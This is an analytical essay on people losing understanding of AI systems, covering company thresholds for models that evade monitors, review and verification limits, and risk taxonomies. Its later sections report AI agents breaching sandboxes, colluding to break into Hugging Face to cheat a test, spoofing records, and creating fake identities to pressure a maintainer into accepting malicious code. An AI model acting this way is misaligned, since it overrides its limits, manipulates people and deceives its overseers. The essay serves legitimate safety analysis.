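In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". According to Pettersen's *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), Horvitz and Robert West argued in a later *Science* editorial that the time in which AI may remain intelligible to people is running short. The editorial also concerns people coming to depend on systems they don't understand.

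The old gap and the widening one need different remedies. Only research into what the weights do can close the old gap, and nobody knows how long that will take. The grid company could stop its own gap from widening by limiting the model to 2,000 lines, starting next week. It would have to decide whether understanding is worth giving up 8,000 lines of possibly useful code.

### Google's thresholds

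Google DeepMind comes close to this idea when it explains why it tracks models' ability to do AI research. It says that this ability, if badly managed, may "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The company has one level for models that accelerate AI research and another for models that automate it.

Neither level measures what people understand. Even if researchers understood every model perfectly, society could become worse at managing AI because laws take three years to pass and new models take three months to build. The grid engineers could also stop understanding their program while AI research continued at its usual pace.

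Speed is still a reasonable warning sign because it leaves less time for study. Suppose researchers need six months to examine a model properly. If a new generation arrives every year, they finish six months before the next one. If a new generation arrives every four months, the model's successor has been in use for two months by the time they finish.

Google's lower-tier level for stealth and situational awareness applies when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

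The level therefore depends partly on what Google knows. Suppose two companies have identical models, but only one has tests good enough to show that its model can't get past the monitors. The other company can't be sure, so only it would have to treat its model as having reached the level. This burden of proof is sensible because a company that knows less has to take more precautions. But a company that is wrongly confident would avoid those precautions.

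Once a model has reached the level, Google may still accept the risk if it thinks the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Judging this well requires an understanding of the model that Google might not have.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, based on how skilled a model is and how well it can hide what it is doing.

| Tier | Skill | Ability to deceive or avoid detection |
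|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily |
| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks | Can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought |
| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control" |

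One of OpenAI's examples for the second tier is a model that can insert subtle software flaws that "survive expert review". People would then have lost the ability to check the model's work as well as its reasoning. Whether a model meets the third tier, like Google's stealth level, depends partly on what the developer can rule out.

Both companies tie the failure of oversight to a model's stealth, but oversight could also fail with an honest model. If a model wrote 500 pages of accurate reasoning for every decision, in a notation that took an expert a month to read, nobody could monitor it properly. Yet OpenAI's upper tiers wouldn't clearly apply, because the model isn't evading anyone. Those tiers also wouldn't cover the five engineers who are out of practice.

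### Anthropic's wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no category for lost understanding. Its threshold for misaligned AI mentions dependence, but as an opportunity for sabotage rather than a cause of fading skill. The threshold covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. The systems must also be capable enough to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

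The policy's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. In the second case, automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A doubled year would bring a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81.

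Anthropic warns that by that stage, AI systems may be doing much of the work behind developers' risk assessments. Much of the key evidence might then be "suspect due to the possibility of manipulation by AI systems", and people reading the safety report could have no good way of knowing whether to believe it. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to treating lost understanding as a danger in itself, though Anthropic is again concerned with deception. An honest model could mislead readers just as badly if it made the same mistake in every analysis.

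Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. This makes sense because no human team could read that much, but people must be able to check the AI that reads the logs. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude's review may catch errors, but it is weak evidence because the assessment is about Claude models.

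Applying such a threshold also takes understanding. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

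On 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast makes sense when waiting for proof would leave no time to prepare. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

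### How it differs from loss of control

People may be able to direct, modify and shut down a system without understanding it, and the reverse is also possible.

| | People can control it | People can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand it** | A toaster | A computer worm that goes on spreading after researchers have read all its code |
| **People don't understand it** | A grid program that engineers can replace at any moment with the old one, which they know well | An AI agent that has copied itself to servers nobody can find, and whose aims nobody knows |

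The researchers who studied the worm know exactly what it does, which helps them write a repair, but they can't install the repair on millions of computers that belong to other people. Similarly, even if scientists someday fully understood an open model's weights, its developer couldn't recall the copies.

The grid program, by contrast, has no aims of its own and hides nothing. Its engineers have lost understanding but kept control, because the old program can still run the grid. If the company deletes the old program to save money, the engineers will be able to switch off the new one only by causing a blackout, so the company might keep running a program it distrusts.

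Loss of understanding can also weaken people's control over a model while they are still able to shut it down. Shutting a program down takes little knowledge of how it works, but modifying it takes much more, because an engineer who changes one part needs to know how the rest will be affected. To direct it reliably, she has to be able to tell whether it followed her instructions. Losing control also reduces understanding, because people know less about a model that evades oversight.

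The grid company could run a drill to find out how much control it still has. On one quiet night each spring, it could switch off the new program and have its engineers run the grid without it. If they manage, the company can keep using a program that nobody fully understands while it tries to explain how the program works. If they can't, it is safer for the company to learn this during the drill than during a storm.

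## Whether losing understanding leads to severe harm

A company can lose its understanding of a system and suffer nothing worse than a large repair bill. To count as a severe risk, the loss would have to lead to many deaths or enormous losses. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. AI systems and the things they make are outgrowing people's ability to study them.
2. People can't oversee what they don't understand.
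3. Without oversight, errors and unintended aims go uncorrected.
4. At a large enough scale, uncorrected errors and aims cause severe harm.

The concern about study and oversight comes from Horvitz and West's editorial *A narrowing window to understand AI* (*Science*, June 2026). They warn, in a sentence Pettersen quotes, that people may come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

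In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future), Grace, Young and Hart (2024) note that people have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works, but developers don't train AI models this way. The argument is that a system nobody understands is more likely to do something undesired, and if the system is powerful, the result could be catastrophic.

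The argument matters even if its premises are uncertain. If someone thinks each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24% (0.7⁴). That would be a high chance of a path to severe harm.

### Code and research that outpace review

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

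Suppose an engineer has 10 hours a week to review code. If the amount she has to read grows from 1,000 lines to 8,000, the time she can spend on each line falls from 36 seconds to 4.5.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, which the company thinks is also somewhat high. But reviewers have to read padded code too, so this caveat is less reassuring about review.

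Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is partly good news, because it means the company waits for its reviewers. It would be dangerous to relieve the bottleneck by asking people to review less.

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but would have left the other two-thirds undetected. Human engineers wrote that code, so the test is also weak evidence of how well one copy of Claude finds another's mistakes.

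It is less clear that people understand each piece of code worse than before. Anthropic's definition of good code requires that another engineer can understand and build on it. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring. If they are right, the individual lines are no harder to follow, but there are far more of them. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", as the argument would predict, but this is only one person's remark.

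Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures who does the work rather than who understands it, and a careful supervisor might understand everything that Claude led.

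Anthropic's monitoring data give a better idea of how little of AI agents' activity people see. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and a second system examined the records afterwards. That system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a person.

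Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged. The agents must therefore produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see roughly one in every one or two million of them through this system.

People also supervise agents directly, and it makes sense to send reviewers the most worrying cases instead of random ones. But the reviewers' knowledge then depends heavily on whether the automated systems pick the right cases.

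More automation could make the gap much wider. Horvitz, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark (Anthropic's co-founder) and others warned of this in a joint paper, which the Greek news site InfoCom covered in *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). As people withdraw from AI research, they may lose both the chance to spot problems and the knowledge to fix them.

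Fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper also notes that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns from research could slow or prevent this.

Pachocki and his co-signatories want companies to report the share of research they have automated, their pace of progress and their use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. Those numbers would measure how fast the work is moving, but not whether anyone understands it. To test that, a company could pick 20 recent changes at random each month and ask the responsible engineers to explain, without AI, what each one does and what would break if they removed it.

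TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that Horvitz and West use "operational opacity" for cases where people can see a system's results but find it increasingly hard to explain how it produces them. They also describe "interactional opacity", in which AI agents communicate in ways that make sense to each other but that people struggle to interpret.

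Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives an early example. In January 2026, people registered more than 2.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI, and some of the agents stopped using English. The article concedes that Moltbook was much closer to "AI slop" than to science. Moltbook is weak evidence about research, where a company could require its agents to write in English. Even then, people might not have time to read what the agents wrote.

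### Checking without understanding

According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West argue that even partial understanding can help to catch risks early, and they don't think people need to understand every line of code or every parameter. They don't go as far as claiming that people can't oversee what they don't understand, which would be too strong.

Pettersen suggests a practical standard, under which a system is intelligible if people can investigate it, challenge it and hold someone accountable for it at the level its use requires. For example, someone refused a loan by a computer program needs to know what information it used and who can reverse a mistake, and a list of the program's weights wouldn't help with that.

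Developers can also test what a system does without knowing how it does it. Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 realistic tasks, chosen at random, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about one in 1,000. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks.

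If a million people use the model every day, the perfect score is still consistent with up to 1,000 failures a day. To be equally confident that there will be no more than one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests. That much assurance might be necessary for software that runs an electricity grid, but not for a recipe assistant.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Horvitz and West worry that models could learn to give the answers evaluators expect. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), evaluations intended to stay difficult for years are also being saturated within months. Once nearly every model gets full marks, developers can no longer use the test to tell which is better.

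Outsiders have even less to go on. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have reproduced or verified what had happened, according to Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*

Mathematical proof is a much stronger substitute for understanding because it can cover every case instead of a sample. For example, the four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 configurations, far too many for most mathematicians to check by hand. Georges Gonthier later verified the whole argument with a proof-checking program. Mathematicians can now be almost certain that the theorem is true, even if they would like a better explanation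 of why.

Checking a proof by computer depends on people agreeing about what the theorem means. Suppose an electricity company asks a model to prove that its grid program will never cut power to a hospital. The model writes a proof with 40,000 steps, and the proof-checking program accepts all of them. But the formal statement defines "hospital" using a list that omits one that opened last year, so the grid program could still cut power to that hospital even though the proof is correct.

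Someone therefore has to understand the statement, even if nobody reads the proof. Not having to read the proof is still a great help, since the statement might fill one page and the proof 1,000.

The same difference matters when a model produces mathematics in bulk. A model might write 500 papers in a month and supply machine-checked proofs for 300 of them. A mathematician might need a day to check that a formal statement matches the paper's claim, and a month to check a proof that no program has verified. Ten mathematicians could check the 300 machine-checked papers in 30 working days. The other 200 would take them 20 months, in which time the model could write 10,000 more papers.

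Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that scientists label such findings as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining them. People could still use the findings, as doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone knew its mechanism. The labels would at least let researchers see how many findings in their field remain unexplained.

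AI research is generally harder to check than mathematics. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes The AI Scientist, a system that wrote three workshop papers, one of which passed peer review. Its common faults included inaccurate citations and incorrect implementations of its own main idea. Anyone can quickly check a citation, but an incorrect implementation may produce believable numbers, and a reviewer will find the mistake only if she knows what the code was supposed to do. Newer systems probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

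Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on AI differs from the way people already rely on experts whose work they can't follow. A human expert understands the work, and others can question her and hold her accountable. If an AI system produces a result that no person understands, the scientific community has nobody to ask. Heidari and Mohseni add that any check on whether AI is accurate or pursues people's ends must not depend entirely on the systems being checked.

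Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and one AI reviewer misses 10% of them, leaving 1,000. If a second reviewer also misses 10% but its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only about 100 flaws remain. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it may miss the same flaws, leaving all 1,000. A company would therefore do better to use another developer's model or a human expert than to run the same model twice.

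Oversight can sometimes work without understanding, but it needs a check that someone has good reason to trust. Heidari and Mohseni accept that human understanding would matter less as a safeguard if people could verify that AI was reliable and aligned. They would still want people to understand science for its own sake and to govern themselves, but those aims are separate from preventing a disaster.

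### Noticing an error and correcting it

Many errors are easy to notice. If a program that runs a power grid causes a blackout every Tuesday, the company can tell that something is wrong without understanding the code, and it can go back to the old program. The errors least likely to be corrected in time are those that rarely have visible effects, like a flaw that matters only in a rare storm, and those that do their damage before anyone can work out the cause.

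Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had an error of the second sort on 1 August 2012. It had installed new software on its servers but missed one, which began to flood the stock market with unintended orders. Staff could see that something was badly wrong but did not know why. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

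This was ordinary software written by people. The case is good evidence that noticing an error isn't enough if nobody understands it quickly. It also shows how high the severity thresholds are, because even this famous failure killed nobody and cost less than half of California's $1 billion threshold.

In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best reply to the claim that oversight will fail. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model itself, from control, which uses measures outside the model. For example, engineers can cut off an agent's internet access without knowing anything about its weights.

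The newsletter argues that known control methods would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, and that control can keep pace with more capable models if society invests in it. It calls for funding to research new methods, turn existing ones into tools that companies can easily use, and make organisational changes to ensure that companies use them. It also argues that the rogue agents' clumsiness is somewhat reassuring, because the public learned about them while they were still far from causing serious harm, and the reaction was fierce.

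Engineers can restrain an agent they don't understand, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but people will use the agent's work outside the restricted environment. A company may install the agent's code in a power station, or a developer may use that code to train the next model. Cutting off the agent's internet access won't reveal a flaw in work it has already delivered.

The reply also depends on companies doing what they should. In the same essay, AI as Normal Technology concedes that it had been "too confident" that companies would take basic control precautions. During a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing power, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, notes that the company considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if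 it helped safety and capability equally. Some safety research also needs expert staff more than computers. Nobody knows what share would be enough, so the figures can't show whether oversight will keep pace.

The clumsiness of past agents is weak evidence about future agents, because the public hears only about incidents that someone detects. If some agents were already good at hiding, the known cases would still look clumsy. People are also doing less of the detection themselves. The independent researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach said they had to use AI to analyse it, according to InfoCom.

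In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan thinks that the newsletter's view of AI is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. People who fear a loss of understanding worry most about this situation. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to, and much of their dispute is about how likely such a discontinuity is and how much warning people would have.

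### How an error becomes a disaster

Grace and colleagues list an objection to their own argument, which is that a technology nobody understands could be riskier than one people do understand and still pose little risk. If a well-understood machine has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, a machine ten times as risky has only a one in a million chance. The argument is incomplete without some way for ignorance to cause harm on a very large scale.

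One way severe harm could happen is if many systems share the same flaw. Suppose 50 electricity companies each use a grid program that has a 1% chance of failing in any given year. If the programs have unrelated flaws, one will fail every two years on average, nearly always while the others are working, so neighbouring companies can send power.

Now suppose that all 50 companies use programs from the same AI model, with the same hidden flaw and the same trigger. There is still an average of one company failure every two years, but now all 50 grids fail on the same night about once a century. No company can send power to another, and thousands of people might die. Of the two cases, only the shared flaw is likely to produce a disaster above the frameworks' severity floors.

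These figures are invented, and real grids have different equipment and operators, so they wouldn't share every flaw. But a few models already write much of the world's software, which makes some shared flaws likely. Using programs with different designs would reduce the danger, even if people understood none of them better.

Severe harm could also arise if models build their successors. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could then compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent but less understood until people lose control.

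Suppose a model does something its developer didn't intend in one of every 100,000 tasks, and each new generation does so twice as often. After ten generations the rate is 1,024 times as high, or about one task in 100. If each generation instead does so half as often, the rate falls to about one in 100 million. Anthropic also takes this more hopeful possibility seriously, since capable and well-aligned models might find solutions that people haven't.

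A developer would want to know as early as possible whether the rate was rising or falling. At the start, though, it would need several hundred thousand tests to tell one in 100,000 from one in 50,000, and a model that recognised the tests could make the results useless. Anthropic admits that people might fail to build the tools needed to tell which trend they were on. In this example, the lack of understanding stops the developer from knowing when to halt, but it doesn't cause the misalignment.

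The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. Professional forecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction below 1%, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting. That is somewhat reassuring about extinction, but it doesn't help a company decide how to treat smaller disasters, such as the failure of 50 grids, which humanity would survive but which would be a catastrophe by any framework's standard.

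The argument that losing understanding leads to severe harm is most convincing for infrastructure and for AI development itself, where one flaw can spread widely before anyone understands it. It is much weaker for most everyday uses. If a bakery can't explain the program that schedules its staff, the worst likely result is that it can't bake one morning.

### Using AI to understand AI

AI may improve people's ability to study AI. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents powered by Claude worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

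The experiment measured success on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that recovered half the gap would score 70%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings with one another.

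This result is striking, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and they could check the agents' success because they already had the correct answers. People who need help supervising a more capable system won't have those answers. A high score also doesn't show why a method works, so automated safety research could itself produce more results that nobody understands.

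Interpretability research tries to work out how a model computes its answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation didn't match the computation they had traced, and nobody could have discovered the mismatch by reading the model's answer alone.

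Tracing the response to even a short prompt also took a person several hours, and adding two numbers is much simpler than running a grid. Interpretability will help with the growing gap only if researchers can automate much of it, and then they will need a way to check the automated explanations.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with eight employees, is looking for a more general solution. Antena 3 reports that they want to find a mathematical formula that would let people know in advance what an AI system will do. If they succeed, a developer might be able to predict rare failures without first seeing them in tests. They haven't found the formula, and several of them believe there is little time left.

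According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West suggest that AI systems that help build other systems should also produce explanations people can examine. They also want agents to communicate in ways people can follow. A developer could train for both, but would still have to test whether the explanations were true, as with any reasoning a model writes out.

Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta, make a broader proposal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to build AI that does research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, so that both get better at research. Developers would create tests of how well a model collaborates and train it to improve, as they already do for programming. People could then steer the work at every step.

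They expect this to be both faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself. Some evidence suggests that people and models currently have different strengths. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged that Anthropic's best model in April 2026 made the better suggestion 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A team that could tell which kind of moment it was in would do better than either the person or the model alone.

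That advantage may not last. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways. Once involving people slows the work down, faster progress will no longer be a reason to keep them involved, and a company racing its rivals will be tempted to leave them out.

Understanding what they make with AI may already slow people down. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes seven work sessions in which people ended up understanding what they had made with AI. They had asked questions or guided the AI critically, and on average they completed only 23% of the task. Five of the seven were experts. This group is tiny, and the study measured only short-term recall, so the slowdown could be quite different in a real job.

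If employers paid only for finished work, even a modest amount of extra effort to understand it would matter. Horvitz and West also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". But people could stop understanding AI's work while still interested in it. A programmer with a Friday deadline might accept code that passes its tests, planning to read it on Monday, and then find another 8,000 lines waiting.

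## How to tell the hazards apart

Researchers who sort AI risks start from different questions, so they can put the same event under different headings. Similarly, if an electricity company's grid program fails and half a city loses power, the police will ask whether someone tampered with the program, the engineers will ask what broke, and the regulator will ask why the company relied on a program nobody could check.

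### Three ways to sort AI risks

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks mainly by who is at fault. Their paper, from Google DeepMind, describes four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
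- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** the harm comes from many people, organisations or systems interacting, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues group the risks by the remedies they need. If the user is the adversary, a developer can refuse requests or restrict access. If the AI system is the adversary, the developer has to train it differently and guard against it as if it were an untrustworthy employee. A mistake has no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering works well, and they expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create.

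*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts hazards by source: malicious use, a race between companies or countries, accidents in organisations, and "rogue AIs" that people can't control. This is more useful to a government, which can negotiate with a rival country but can't retrain a company's model. It also classifies some hazards oddly. If a thief steals a model because its developer had weak security, the theft appears under organisational accidents, even though the thief is malicious.

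The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists effects, such as cyberattacks and job losses, under the headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts manipulation under malicious use. It treats the weakening of people's critical thinking as a systemic risk, but it discusses developers' poor understanding of their own models as a difficulty in managing risks, not as a risk. (By "systemic" it means the effects of widespread AI use across society. The European AI Act uses the same word for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

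The table applies the three schemes to five events. Some of the placements are inferences from the definitions.

| Event | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to deceive victims | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| An AI agent deceives its developer's staff to escape monitoring | Misalignment | Rogue AI | Malfunction |
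| An agent overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair | Mistake | Organisational accident | Malfunction |
| Rival developers skip safety tests to release first | Structural risk | AI race | A difficulty in managing risks |
| People stop checking what a chatbot tells them | Probably structural risk | AI race, which includes dependence on AI | Systemic risk |

Deception appears in the first two rows, under different headings in every scheme. No scheme has a main heading for manipulation or for the loss of human understanding.

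### An actor, a means and a condition

In a burglary, the burglar is an actor, his crowbar is a means, and the broken street lamp outside is a condition that helps him. These are different parts of the same event, so describing it doesn't require choosing among them.

One event can involve all three hazards because the terms describe different things. Misuse refers to the actions of a malicious user, manipulation to a way of influencing people, and loss of understanding to people's ignorance of a system they rely on.

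Suppose a saboteur wants an electricity company to install a faulty update to its grid program. He has a model write a safety report for the company's manager, with praise for her past decisions, an invented deadline and a warning that rivals have already installed the update. No engineer understands the program any more, so nobody can tell her that the report is wrong, and she approves the update. The saboteur has misused the model to manipulate the manager, and he succeeded because the company had lost its understanding of the program.

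Each element also offered a separate chance to prevent the blackout. The model's developer could have closed the saboteur's account, the manager could have checked the deadline, or the company could have kept an engineer who knew the program. If an investigator recorded only "misuse", the company might improve its defences against saboteurs and still have nobody who could spot an honest mistake in the next update.

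### Three tests

Three tests help to identify which hazards an event involves.

**Intent** separates misuse from misalignment. An event is misuse if the user intends the harm, or knows about it and goes ahead. It is misalignment if only the AI system does. Here, a system "intends" something if it behaves as though it were planning, whether or not it has a mind.

One way to tell the hazards apart is by the **route** through which the harm occurs. Harm that works by getting around a person's judgement involves manipulation, while harm that works through a software flaw or a pathogen may not. If the harm continues because nobody can tell that anything is wrong, a loss of understanding is part of the route.

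**Safeguard.** Someone might be able to stop the hazard at the user's account, in the model's training, inside the developer's own offices or at the target. Knowing where it can be stopped shows whether the safeguards that come with a hazard category are in the right place, but it doesn't identify the hazard.

### A romance scam

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to court 300 lonely people at once, pretending to be an engineer working abroad. After three months of affectionate messages, he asks each for $4,000 to pay a hospital bill.

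The fraudster intends the harm and causes it by exploiting his victims' affection and trust, so this is both misuse and manipulation. Loss of understanding plays no real part because, although the victims don't know who is writing to them, anyone at the developer who read the conversations could see what was happening.

The developer could notice the pattern and close the account. If the fraudster runs an open model on his own computer, the developer can't do that, and the last chance to stop the fraud is for a bank to delay the payment or for the victim's sister to ask why the engineer never makes a video call.

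If one victim in ten pays, the fraudster takes $120,000. A thousand equally successful fraudsters would take $120 million, which is far below California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident, and their frauds would be separate incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. This harm is easy to categorize, but it is harder to decide whether a framework for severe risks should cover it at all.

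The category is less obvious if a company trains and sells a chatbot specifically for romance fraud. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use that goes against the developer's wishes, so their definition excludes this case, where the developer intends the fraud. The victims lose their money in the same way, but safeguards that depend on the developer won't help them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

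In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, they got online, left messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a post with the same title as METR's that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into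 accepting it.

The agents gained nothing by this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they had read about a version of the test that checked how they found each answer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, which most of the agents already had.

No user wanted the attack, so it wasn't misuse. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent either. The agents are harder to describe. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet one agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

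Both descriptions can be true. A man who breaks a window to escape the cold may not want to harm the owner, but he knows he is breaking the window. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment requires only that the system knowingly causes the harm. The agents' written reasoning is fairly good evidence that some of them knew they were causing it.

The attack worked through software rather than by influencing anyone's judgement, so it wasn't manipulation in the usual sense. But the agents did influence one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected. A developer that runs thousands of agents should watch for agents pressuring one another, even though no person is the target.

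Loss of understanding explains at most part of what happened. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July didn't know how much agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, but OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The agents reasoned in readable English, so people could have understood what was happening if they had connected the evidence. The investigators also found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts they examined, which noze also reports. This is more troubling, because fake records would mislead even a careful reader.

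### The fake contributors

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise in the same month. It ran 122 attempts at difficult hacking exercises, and in ten of them agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran without the filters that normally prevent misuse, took the other two.

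In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Scientific American, the agent researched the project's maintainers, then created fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. DHInsights adds that the agent altered the record when it was caught, and contrasts this case with those in which machines attack only other machines.

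The agent tried to get around the maintainer's judgement by making it look as though several people supported its code, which is manipulation by almost any definition. No malicious user was involved, so the case does not fit well in a classification that treats manipulation purely as a kind of misuse.

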